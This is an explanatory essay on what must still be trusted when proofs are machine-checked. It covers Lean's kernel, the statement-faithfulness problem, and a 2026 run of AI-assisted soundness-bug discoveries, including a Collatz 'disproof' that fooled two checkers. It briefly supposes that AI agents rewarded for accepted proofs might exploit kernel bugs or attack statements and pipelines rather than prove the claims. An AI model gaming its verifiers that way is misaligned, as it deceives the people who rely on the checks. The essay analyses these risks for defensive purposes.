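# What still has to be trusted when the proof checker is small

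## What a proof checker checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs step by step. An automated theorem prover, by contrast, takes only a statement and either finds a proof or fails, as van Doorn explained in *The internals of Lean* (2024). The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians have used such systems to check the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, and engineers have used Isabelle to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

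Until recently people wrote nearly all machine-checked proofs by hand. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the one for the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a team of its Claude agents had written in 11 days. No referee will read a proof that long. On the usual account of proof assistants, none needs to, because a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, so a reader who trusts the kernel can ignore who or what wrote the proof. Whether that is right depends on what the kernel's approval covers.

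### Statements and proofs as types

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the system most popular with mathematicians. A Lean file consists mainly of definitions and theorems. A definition names an object or a property, such as being a prime number. A theorem consists of a formal statement, which is an exact proposition in Lean's language, and a proof of it. Both can use anything earlier in the file or imported from a library, which is a collection of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines, by Hales's count. Lean's mathematics ultimately rests on a few axioms, which are propositions that Lean accepts without proof.

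Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type ℕ, the natural numbers, and the squaring function has type ℕ → ℕ because it takes a natural number and returns one. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of a Lean tutorial, introduces a type called Prop whose members are propositions. Each proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. So a proof of p → q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and a proof of "for all x, P(x)" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x).

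Take the claim that "p and q" implies "q and p", or p ∧ q → q ∧ p. One proof is the expression

`fun h => And.intro h.right h.left`

Here h stands for an assumed proof of p ∧ q. The term h.right extracts the proof of q from it, h.left extracts the proof of p, and And.intro combines two proofs, in the order given, into a proof of the conjunction. The whole expression has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, so it proves the claim. If h.left and h.right were swapped, Lean would reject the proof because the expression would have a different type, p ∧ q → p ∧ q.

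Checking a proof has now become a matter of computing the type of an expression, which a fairly short program can do. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, sets out a pared-down version of Lean's core language that has six forms of expression and about a dozen typing rules. The rule for applying a function reads:

if f : ∀x : α. β and a : α, then f a : β[x ↦ a]

where β[x ↦ a] is β with a put in place of x. This one rule covers two familiar steps of logic, applying a general theorem to a particular case and inferring q from p → q together with p. Another rule brings in computation. If two types reduce to the same thing, an expression of the one also counts as an expression of the other, which is why "both sides are identical" will do as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

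### From source file to kernel

*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes how Lean processes a file. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros replace shorthand with more basic syntax. The elaborator then translates the result into the core language, filling in the many details the author left out. For example, 3 ≤ n does not specify whether 3 is a natural number or a real one, or which of many order relations ≤ denotes, so the elaborator has to infer both from the context. It also rewrites recursive definitions into a restricted form that guarantees that the recursion ends.

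Proofs go through elaboration too. An author can write the proof term directly, as in the example above, but longer proofs consist mostly of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction on n". Each tactic runs a small program that builds part of the term. An AI prover also outputs source text containing tactics or terms, and Lean processes it the same way as text written by a person.

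The kernel then receives a name, a type (the formal statement) and a term (the proof). It computes the term's type and compares that type with the statement. If they match, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, the record of everything that later commands may use. Lean works through a file one command at a time, so each definition and theorem has to pass the kernel before the next can rely on it. A compiler separately turns definitions into executable programs, and the kernel does not check this compilation.

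The kernel can stay small because the elaborator fills in missing details before the kernel receives the term. A faulty tactic may produce a broken term, but the term then fails the type check, and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. Lean's manual therefore states that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, the property that the system never proves anything false. The same reasoning applies when a careless or dishonest AI proposes the term.

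The kernel cannot check whether the elaborator translated the statement correctly. The elaborator produces both the proof term and its type, which is the formal statement, and the kernel has nothing else to compare that type with. A garbled proof will fail the check, but if the elaborator garbles the statement, the kernel may accept a valid proof of something else.

### What acceptance means

Write E for the environment, S for the statement and t for the proof term. When the kernel accepts a theorem, it has established

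E ⊢ t : S

or in words: given the definitions in E, the statement S follows from the axioms in E. Both halves of that sentence matter. If someone changes a definition in E, the same line of text can become a different claim, and if someone adds an axiom, more claims become provable.

The axioms are easy to inspect. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly, and for ordinary mathematics the list has at most three entries. The first, `propext`, makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. `Quot.sound` makes related elements of a type equal in the quotient formed by grouping them together. Lean's reference manual treats all three as standard and benign. Any other entry needs an explanation. The entry `sorryAx` means that part of a proof is missing and "sorry", Lean's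 placeholder, was used instead. A custom axiom means that the theorem is established only if that axiom is true, and an author can declare a false axiom and derive anything from it.

How far to trust the standard axioms and rules is a mathematical question with a fairly good answer. Carneiro showed that the logic of the previous version of Lean is consistent if ordinary set theory (ZFC) is consistent together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) gave a tighter result for formulas of second-order arithmetic, which are statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Such a formula is provable in Lean's type theory exactly when it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a formula, so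 a Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof exists in that set theory, provided that the software implements the type theory correctly.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted result to deserve belief. For a Lean theorem, it includes the kernel, the compiler and runtime the kernel depends on, the hardware, and the parts of the front end that determine what the statement means. It doesn't include tactics, proof search or the author of the proof. The base can fail, since kernels have had bugs and build tools can give misleading results. Even if it were flawless, people would still have to work out what the theorem means. The Lean manual separates that question from whether the theorem has a valid proof, which is the only one of the two that Lean can settle.

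### Two ways to keep the checker small

A proof system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it can write out each proof in full, as elementary logical steps, so that a small independent program can check it. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician behind Automath, an early proof checker. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the proof script, which the user types, from the proof object, which is the low-level construction. The criterion concerns only the proof object, which in Lean and Rocq is the proof term. Someone who distrusts Lean and its developers can write their own checker and run it on the exported terms. People have written such checkers. As of October 2026, Lean ships with four kernels besides the official one, and one of them checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, as de Moura reported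 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

Robin Milner came to the other design because he kept running out of memory. His first system, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs on a 1972 machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. He used the programming language itself to stop programs from simply declaring a proposition to be a theorem. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) explains that a data type called thm hides its internals, and the only ways to obtain a value of that type are to take an axiom or to call a function that implements an inference rule. One such function might take the theorems p → q and p and return the theorem q, raising an error if the two do not fit together. Users can write proof-search programs of any complexity on top of these functions,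 but the language's type checker rejects code that tries to build a thm any other way. As a result, "all values of type thm must be theorems", according to the 1979 preface quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012).

Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants follow this LCF approach. Their kernels can be tiny, and HOL Light's is several hundred lines of code, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). The drawback is that a sceptic has nothing to recheck. The only evidence for a theorem is that the program ran, so believing it means trusting both the kernel's code and the type system of the language it is written in. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, makes this dependence explicit.

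Paulson, who created Isabelle, considers that trade-off worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared stored proofs to a spare car towed everywhere on a trailer. This argument from track record doesn't address the other use of a proof object, which is to let a reader who distrusts the official kernel check the proof without running that kernel.

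Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust) usually have no kernel in either sense. The programmer annotates the code with conditions that must hold when a function starts and when it ends. The tool converts the code and conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution. Suppose a function returns −x when x is negative and x otherwise, and its result must be at least 0. For the first branch, the solver searches for an integer x with x < 0 and −x < 0. The branch passes if the solver reports that none exists.

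In normal use, no smaller program rechecks the solver's answer, so the trusted computing base includes both the solver, a large and heavily optimised piece of software, and the translation from code to formulas. Users accept this because the solver finds most of the proofs without help. Some Lean tactics offer similar convenience but leave a record of what was trusted. For example, bv_decide, which settles questions about fixed-width binary numbers, relies on compiled code for part of the work and records the outcome as an extra axiom in the theorem's axiom list.

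### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a plausible but wrong way to write this in Lean. With other letters for the variables, it amounts to:

∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ

Lean compiles this definition, which shows only that the statement is a well-formed proposition. The proposition is false because ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and both sides equal 0 when x = y = z = 0 and n = 3.

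A proof of it would be a function, h, that takes any four natural numbers x, y, z and n, and a proof that n ≥ 3, and returns a proof that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ. By the application rule, applying h to 0, 0, 0, 3 and a proof that 3 ≥ 3 gives a result of type 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³. In Lean, this abbreviates "0³ + 0³ = 0³ implies False", where False is a proposition with no proofs. Both sides of the equation compute to 0, so the equation has an immediate proof, and applying the result to that proof produces a proof of False. These steps, written as a function of h, are a valid proof of the statement's negation. As long as the logic is consistent and the kernel is correct, the kernel will never accept a proof of the statement itself, whether a person or an AI searches for one.

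Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is split across three definitions. The first covers all exponents from 3 upwards and refers to the second, which limits the numbers to natural numbers and refers to the third. The third contains the equation and requires all three numbers to be nonzero, which excludes the trivial solutions. Anthropic reported that its agents' proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that a comparison tool had matched the theorem's statement to Mathlib's. To learn what the 13 million lines prove, a reader can therefore start from a few lines of Mathlib and the definitions they depend on.

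Allowing zero made the claim too strong, which at worst wastes somebody's time. An error that makes the claim too weak is more dangerous. If the author had listed both n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2 as assumptions, no n could satisfy them, so the statement would be vacuously true, and a one-line proof of it would pass every kernel and every axiom check.

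## Whether a smaller checker removes trust or moves it

Improving the kernel does nothing about vacuous statements. From cases like these, some people conclude that machine checking mostly moves trust from one place to another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A small kernel, which people can read and whose verdicts other checkers can repeat, rarely accepts a wrong proof.
2. Acceptance does not show that the formal statement is faithful to the intended claim, or that the software around the kernel reported the result correctly.
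3. Errors of those two kinds are a good deal more common than kernel errors.
4. So most of the remaining doubt about an accepted result concerns the statement and the pipeline.

The argument needs premise 3 to get from 2 to 4, because a kind of error that the kernel cannot catch may still be very rare.

### Reading the checker instead of the proof

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined someone handing over a few computer files and saying they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack split the problem of how the recipient could come to believe this into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?"

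The question "Is it a theorem?" is about whether the files contain a valid derivation in some formal logic. A machine can answer that, but then the recipient needs a reason to believe the machine. Pollack proposed an independent checker of the kind the de Bruijn criterion requires, short enough for a person to read and understand like a proof in a journal. He was partly answering Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that theorems become credible through a social process of reading and discussion, and that machine-made proofs can never go through it. A short checker can go through that process even if the proofs it checks are far too long for people to read.

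This works only for people who read the checker. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. For readers in his position, premise 1 rests on what other people report about the kernel.

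The checker also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Pollack thought it unlikely that a bug in these would cause a checker to accept a wrong proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would agree on the same mistake. A bug in the checker's own code would show up on every platform, so he also recommended running different checkers for the same logic. He conceded that trust in any computer still depends partly on physics, which nobody can check by reading code. He also conceded that formally verifying the compiler, the operating system and the rest would produce an enormous proof, which people could believe only by trusting a checker.

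In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, described a C compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the Unix login program. The compiler also recognises its own source code, and when it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the result. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source. Each new compiler will still insert the back door, but nobody will find it by reading the source of the compiler or the login program. The same method could make a proof checker accept any proof that contains a secret marker, and reading the checker's source wouldn't reveal it. Building the checker with several unrelated compilers probably would, unless the attacker had corrupted those as well. So premise 1 is most secure when several checkers on several platforms agree about a proof.

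The question "What theorem is it?" remains. Pollack held that a machine cannot answer it, because doing so means comparing a formal statement with an informal one. The reader has to examine the formal statement, any extra assumptions, and every definition the statement uses directly or indirectly, but can skip the lemmas. The reader also has to trust the software that displays the statement, assumptions and definitions as text, because the checker works on an internal data structure. According to *QED at Large*, this worry led to Freek Wiedijk's later notion of "Pollack-inconsistency", which concerns how a checker prints and parses formulas.

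### Fetzer's objection

The best-known attack on formal verification starts from a version of premise 2 about programs. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. He argued that deduction can establish facts about algorithms, but that people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, and therefore with some uncertainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that people could in principle work out from a program's text alone all the consequences of running it in a given environment.

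Ten researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since verification researchers didn't promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer's printed response was nearly as rude, but it clarified his view and showed that the two sides disagreed about less than their tone suggests. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to real machines and is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it guarantees performance.

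The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel for mathematicians later in 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Three of Fetzer's other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had defended verification as a physical science that aims at accurate prediction, and had argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. Barwise broadly agreed about the gap. A correctness proof is a theorem about a mathematical model of a computer, as in any applied mathematics, and models of computers are better than most. He was more worried about programs that correctly carry out an algorithm nobody needed. He wrote that many bugs in released software arise because the designers failed to anticipate some situation or use, not because of program errors. He also thought users and their surroundings much harder to model than computers. Barwise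 gave no counts, so his claim about bugs is only an informed impression, but premise 3 requires a claim of this kind.

Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible also has a very short refutation. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, it requires nothing, so every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. This shows that a real program can be verified, but also that "verified" may mean very little to someone who hasn't read the specification.

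Paulson (2025) gives a more practical answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Programmers usually assume that the hardware and compiler work, and people who verify a security design usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. He wrote that each assumption needs some kind of attention, though not necessarily a formal proof.

### Whether a machine could check the statement

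Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply Fetzer's objection to mathematics, replacing the physical machine with an informal question. Suppose someone wants to check mechanically that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. A mechanical check compares formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, say S′. Someone then has to check that S′ means the same as Q, which is the original problem again. At some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement matches the informal question, and Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no tool can ever do this.

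That conclusion seems too strong. In a footnote, Pollack had imagined a distant future in which mathematicians state new conjectures formally from the outset, using formal definitions that everyone already accepts. There would then be no informal original to compare the conjectures with, and people would have judged the definitions once, when they adopted them. Fermat's Last Theorem is partly in this position already, since Mathlib had a formal statement of it before Anthropic's agents proved it. The regress also doesn't rule out asking a language model to read S and Q and give an opinion, which, like a person's, would be fallible evidence and not a proof.

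Premise 2 also needs a small qualification, because acceptance by a sound kernel does rule out mistranslations that are false, such as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero.

### How much a better checker helps

Suppose a claim is wrong even though the system reported a proof of it as accepted. If the formal statement is faithful, then it is false too, and no correct proof of it exists, provided that the axioms themselves are sound. So either the checker accepted an incorrect proof, or the pipeline reported an acceptance that the checker never gave for that statement. Every case of this kind involves at least one of three errors, and the probability that at least one of them occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities:

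P(claim wrong though accepted) ≤ P(checker errs) + P(statement unfaithful) + P(pipeline errs)

Each probability is a share of all accepted results, and the three errors need not be independent. The figures in this table are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| | Ordinary checker | Checker 1,000 times better | Ordinary checker, half as many unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker errs | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
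| Statement unfaithful | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Pipeline errs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Upper bound | 6.1% | about 6.0% | 3.6% |

With these numbers, a thousandfold improvement in the checker hardly matters, and even a perfect checker would leave the bound at 6%. But this result depends on the 5% and the 1%. If both were 0.001%, the same improvement would cut the bound from about 0.1% to about 0.002%, which would justify a great deal of work. The argument therefore relies heavily on premise 3, which only counts of actual errors can support.

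The bound can also exaggerate the danger. If an author formalizes a true claim badly, the case counts towards the 5% even though nobody ends up believing anything false.

### What "moves" could mean

The arithmetic supports only a modest version of the idea that trust moves. Once the doubt about the proof has nearly gone, the total doubt is lower, and most of what remains is about the statement and the pipeline. Those doubts were always there, so nothing has really moved. Pollack held something like this view. Readers of an ordinary journal proof also have to work out what the theorem means, and he thought this was no harder with a formal proof.

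Kallel and El Louadi make the stronger claim that the other doubts grow. Someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so checks in passing that the statement makes sense. That check is lost when a kernel replaces the reader. They compare two releases by OpenAI. In May 2026 it announced a counterexample to a conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the same day five mathematicians posted a version they had digested and verified. In August it published ten results with Lean proofs that used only the standard axioms. One was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Within a day a critic claimed that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. Four weeks later the dispute was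 still going on, and Kallel and El Louadi could find no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

This is weaker evidence of growing doubt about statements than it looks. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that they have two cases from one company. They also report that the formal statement includes the disputed property, with its standard definition, and that the critic's complaint was about whether the construction has that property. An accepted Lean proof settles that question if the definitions are right and the kernel is sound. So the episode may be better evidence of people's reluctance to rely on a kernel than of an unfaithful statement. The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the kernel's size. It operates when people stop reading proofs, and anyone who reads the proof as well as running the checker loses nothing.

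Attackers, and AI systems that gain from having their proofs accepted, could also shift their efforts as the checker improves. If the kernel becomes too hard to fool, statements and pipelines are easier targets, and their share of errors could rise.

### 93 lines of specification, 60,000 lines of proof

The strongest reason to think that trust shrinks is that people have much less to read. *Formally verified 3D CSG*, a July 2026 announcement by the programmer permute, describes a Lean program that computes the intersection of two solids, each given as a triangle mesh. AI wrote the program's 1,000-plus lines of code and more than 60,000 lines of proof that it meets its specification. The 93-line specification defines the surface of the resulting mesh exactly and requires the triangles to fit together properly. A reviewer who trusts Lean only has to read those 93 lines and run the checker.

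Ratios like this are common. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements in OpenAI's August release, a ratio of 379 to 1. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats comparing a formal statement with the intended claim as a much smaller job than checking the proof.

For software, though, the saving in reading should be measured against the program, not the proof. Without verification, nobody would have written the 60,000 lines of proof, and a cautious user would have read or tested the program itself. The saving is then about 11 to 1, and it can be much smaller. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has around 6,000 lines of compiler and around 4,000 lines that define what programs mean in the languages it handles (Donaldson, 2026). A reader who had to study all of those definitions would save only a third of the work. The reader still gets a much better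 guarantee in return, since the proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. The objection is right that less has to be trusted, but how much less depends on what the short text leaves the reader to work out.

A line of a specification can be hard to check because it depends on a choice made elsewhere. permute defined a mesh's solid as the points inside the mesh, excluding its surface. That works for intersections. Suppose someone adapts the specification to unions by changing ∩ to ∪, and applies it to two cubes that share a face. The points on that face lie on the surface of both cubes, so they belong to neither solid, nor to their union. But they lie inside the single block that any user would want as the answer, so the correct block fails the specification. A reader who looked only at the changed line would probably miss the problem. permute had spotted it, and proposed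 a different definition for unions that includes the surface.

The order of two phrases can also matter. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a sphere packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 note observing that c may depend on the packing, though the intended statement uses one c for all packings. In English, "for every packing there is a c" and "there is a c for every packing" look almost the same, and their formal versions differ only in the order of their quantifiers. The slip is mild, because c/r shrinks to zero either way as the ball grows, so the limiting density of each packing still obeys the bound. But someone had to notice the slip and work out that it was mild, and the kernel could not help with either.

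The proof also doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. permute once saw what looked like holes in a finished mesh. The verified program had computed the right answer in exact fractions, but unverified code caused the fault when it converted them into the less precise numbers a graphics card uses. The proof doesn't guarantee speed either, and permute expects the program to be slower than an established unverified one.

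Some lines take far longer to judge than others. One commenter on permute's announcement would rather face thousands of lines of bad code than 93 lines of formal mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi found 218 new definitions in the statement files of OpenAI's August release, some of which redefine standard notions. For example, the statement of a result about lattices includes its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. They estimate that reading the 223 lines on Connes's conjecture would take an afternoon, but certifying them would take days and require a specialist in the field who is also fluent in Lean. They recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever these exist, even if the statement files get longer.

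## How well small checkers have held up against AI search for bugs

Premise 1, that a small kernel rarely accepts a wrong proof, had a good record until 2026. People did periodically report soundness bugs in Rocq, which Carneiro attributes to the many interacting features in its kernel. Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly to avoid such bugs, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history.

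A clean record of this kind partly reflects how hard people have looked for bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026. He also recalls that, as the models wrote more and longer proofs that year, some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for.

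### From Rocq to the Collatz conjecture

The first case was Rocq. Tristan Stérin's *In search of falsehood* (March 2026) reported seven soundness bugs in it, found with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In July Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel would accept certain definitions containing a variable that nothing in the definition introduces. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note for the fix of 22 July, says that a malicious metaprogram could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of False or any other statement. Mathematicians use metaprograms, which Lean runs while it processes a file, to define notation and tactics, but a metaprogram can also send a declaration directly to the kernel. The release note treats the bug as minor because a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had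 more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who followed the standard advice for suspect proofs, which is to export the proof and check it in a separate process.

That advice proved insufficient three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False, from which any statement follows, so the flaw had nothing to do with Collatz. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later, according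 to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), which recounts both events.

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The type is nested if its definition puts it inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type, here a special list type for trees. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never type-checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-typed expression there was enough to derive False.

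Lean's elaborator does check the position, so an ordinary definition could not have triggered the bug. Kumar's file bypassed the elaborator and sent the declaration directly to the kernel. Exporting the proof to a separate process did not help this time, because the official kernel had the same bug there.

Nanoda checked the position that the official kernel never inspected, but it had its own bug. It lacked a check on expressions that extract a field from a structure, and the file contained an expression in that position that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner attributed the timing to models strong enough to find such bugs having just become available.

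Kumar, who co-wrote the verified proof checker Candle, was not trying to fool anyone for long. According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the "disproof" to launch a company that relies on Candle. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could find the cheat.

### The bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the results of that first search alongside the two July bugs. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more ways to prove False, all reported by Selsam using OpenAI's internal models. Altogether, the notes describe eight definite soundness bugs, one of them in the runtime beneath the kernel,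 and a ninth possible one.

| Fix released | Found by | What went wrong | What nanoda did with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel let a stray variable through | Not reported |
| 28 July | Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped an argument in nested types | An old version accepted it, because of a different bug |
| 10 August | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | A fault in the module system | Rejected it |
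| 10 August | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | The kernel overlooked that some types might be propositions | Rejected it |
| 10 August | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | User-chosen names could clash with the kernel's internal ones | Rejected it |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Earlier comparisons could change the result of later ones | Rejected it |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI models | A safety test returned "no" when it should have stopped | Accepted it |
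| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI models | A counter in the runtime could overflow | Not affected |

The table leaves out bugs elsewhere in Lean, such as the string-handling error behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

Most of these bugs are everyday programming mistakes with unusual consequences. For example, to save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it counted a and c as equal too. That inference is mathematically valid, but the kernel's direct test is incomplete and might have failed to match a with c. Whether the kernel treated the two as equal therefore depended on which comparisons it had made earlier, and a hostile file could exploit the inconsistency.

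The faulty safety test was part of how Lean's kernel stops people from extracting data from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so without this rule someone could put 0 in one proof and 1 in another, and conclude that 0 = 1. The test was supposed to recognise propositions, but when it couldn't classify a type, it returned "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the expression, and the kernel didn't apply the rule.

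The runtime bug is more of a problem for premise 1, because reading the kernel would not have revealed it. Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a hostile file could push a count past its maximum, corrupt the object and produce a proof of False, even if the kernel's own code had no bugs.

### Two checkers and one attacker

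A second checker protects very well against accidents. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a million, for unrelated reasons. Both will then accept about one flawed proof in a trillion. Someone searching for exploits has much better odds, because they can trigger a bug deliberately, however rarely it comes up by accident. If each checker has a one-in-ten chance of containing a usable bug on a given day, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that both do, and the attacker then only needs to build one file that triggers both bugs.

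Not every pair of bugs can be combined in this way, but the Collatz bug was particularly well suited to it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) points out that the official kernel ignored one expression completely, so an attacker could choose that expression to exploit a bug in the other checker.

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users need current versions of both. That seems fair, since the latest nanoda would apparently have rejected the file on the day Kumar published it. But the next exploit might not depend on a bug that someone has already fixed, and the September exploit of the faulty safety test got past both programs.

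A checker may also be only partly independent of the official kernel. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. But the Lean developers believe it did not have the September bug that nanoda shared. Which checker is more useful as a second check therefore depends on the bug.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, gives an idea of how often separately written checkers fail on the same proof. In late November 2026 it was running 36 checkers, several of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those accepted the same one, although the six are written in five programming languages between them. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of sister projects, so they don't count as six separate failures. Even so, checkers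 written in different languages can clearly make the same mistake.

One likely reason is that Lean's rules are partly defined by whatever the official kernel accepts. One contributor to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* would like to end this. Without a complete specification, people who write a new checker have to take some of its behaviour from existing ones, and they can copy errors too.

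### What belongs in a kernel

Paulson took the Collatz episode as evidence against Lean's whole design. On 30 July he remarked that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes from Selsam's first search. At least one of them would have got past the official kernel even if the proof had been exported and checked in a separate run. Nobody discovered these bugs by running nanoda, so Paulson's remark may still be true, but a user who had run it would have been protected.

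Paulson's other complaint, about the size of the kernel, is more convincing. Lean and Rocq build inductive types into the kernel, and Paulson compares this to what Bertrand Russell called theft as opposed to honest toil, meaning postulating what one wants instead of deriving it. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive inductive types. They turn an inductive definition into an operation on sets and take the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. To define a recursive function, they prove that a function with the required properties exists. These derivations happen outside the kernel and use only a handful of primitive axioms, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to readers who care most about soundness.

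The 2026 bugs partly support Paulson's view. The Collatz bug and the name clash both involved nested inductive types, and the exploit based on earlier comparisons corrupted a rule that the kernel generates for an inductive type. But a kernel without inductive types can still let a stray variable through, and a bug in its runtime can still defeat it.

Lean's developers seem to be moving towards simpler checkers. Breitner has written lean-inductive-models, which takes steps towards translating inductive types into forms that a simpler checker could handle. It rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the comparison bug. Another developer, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels.

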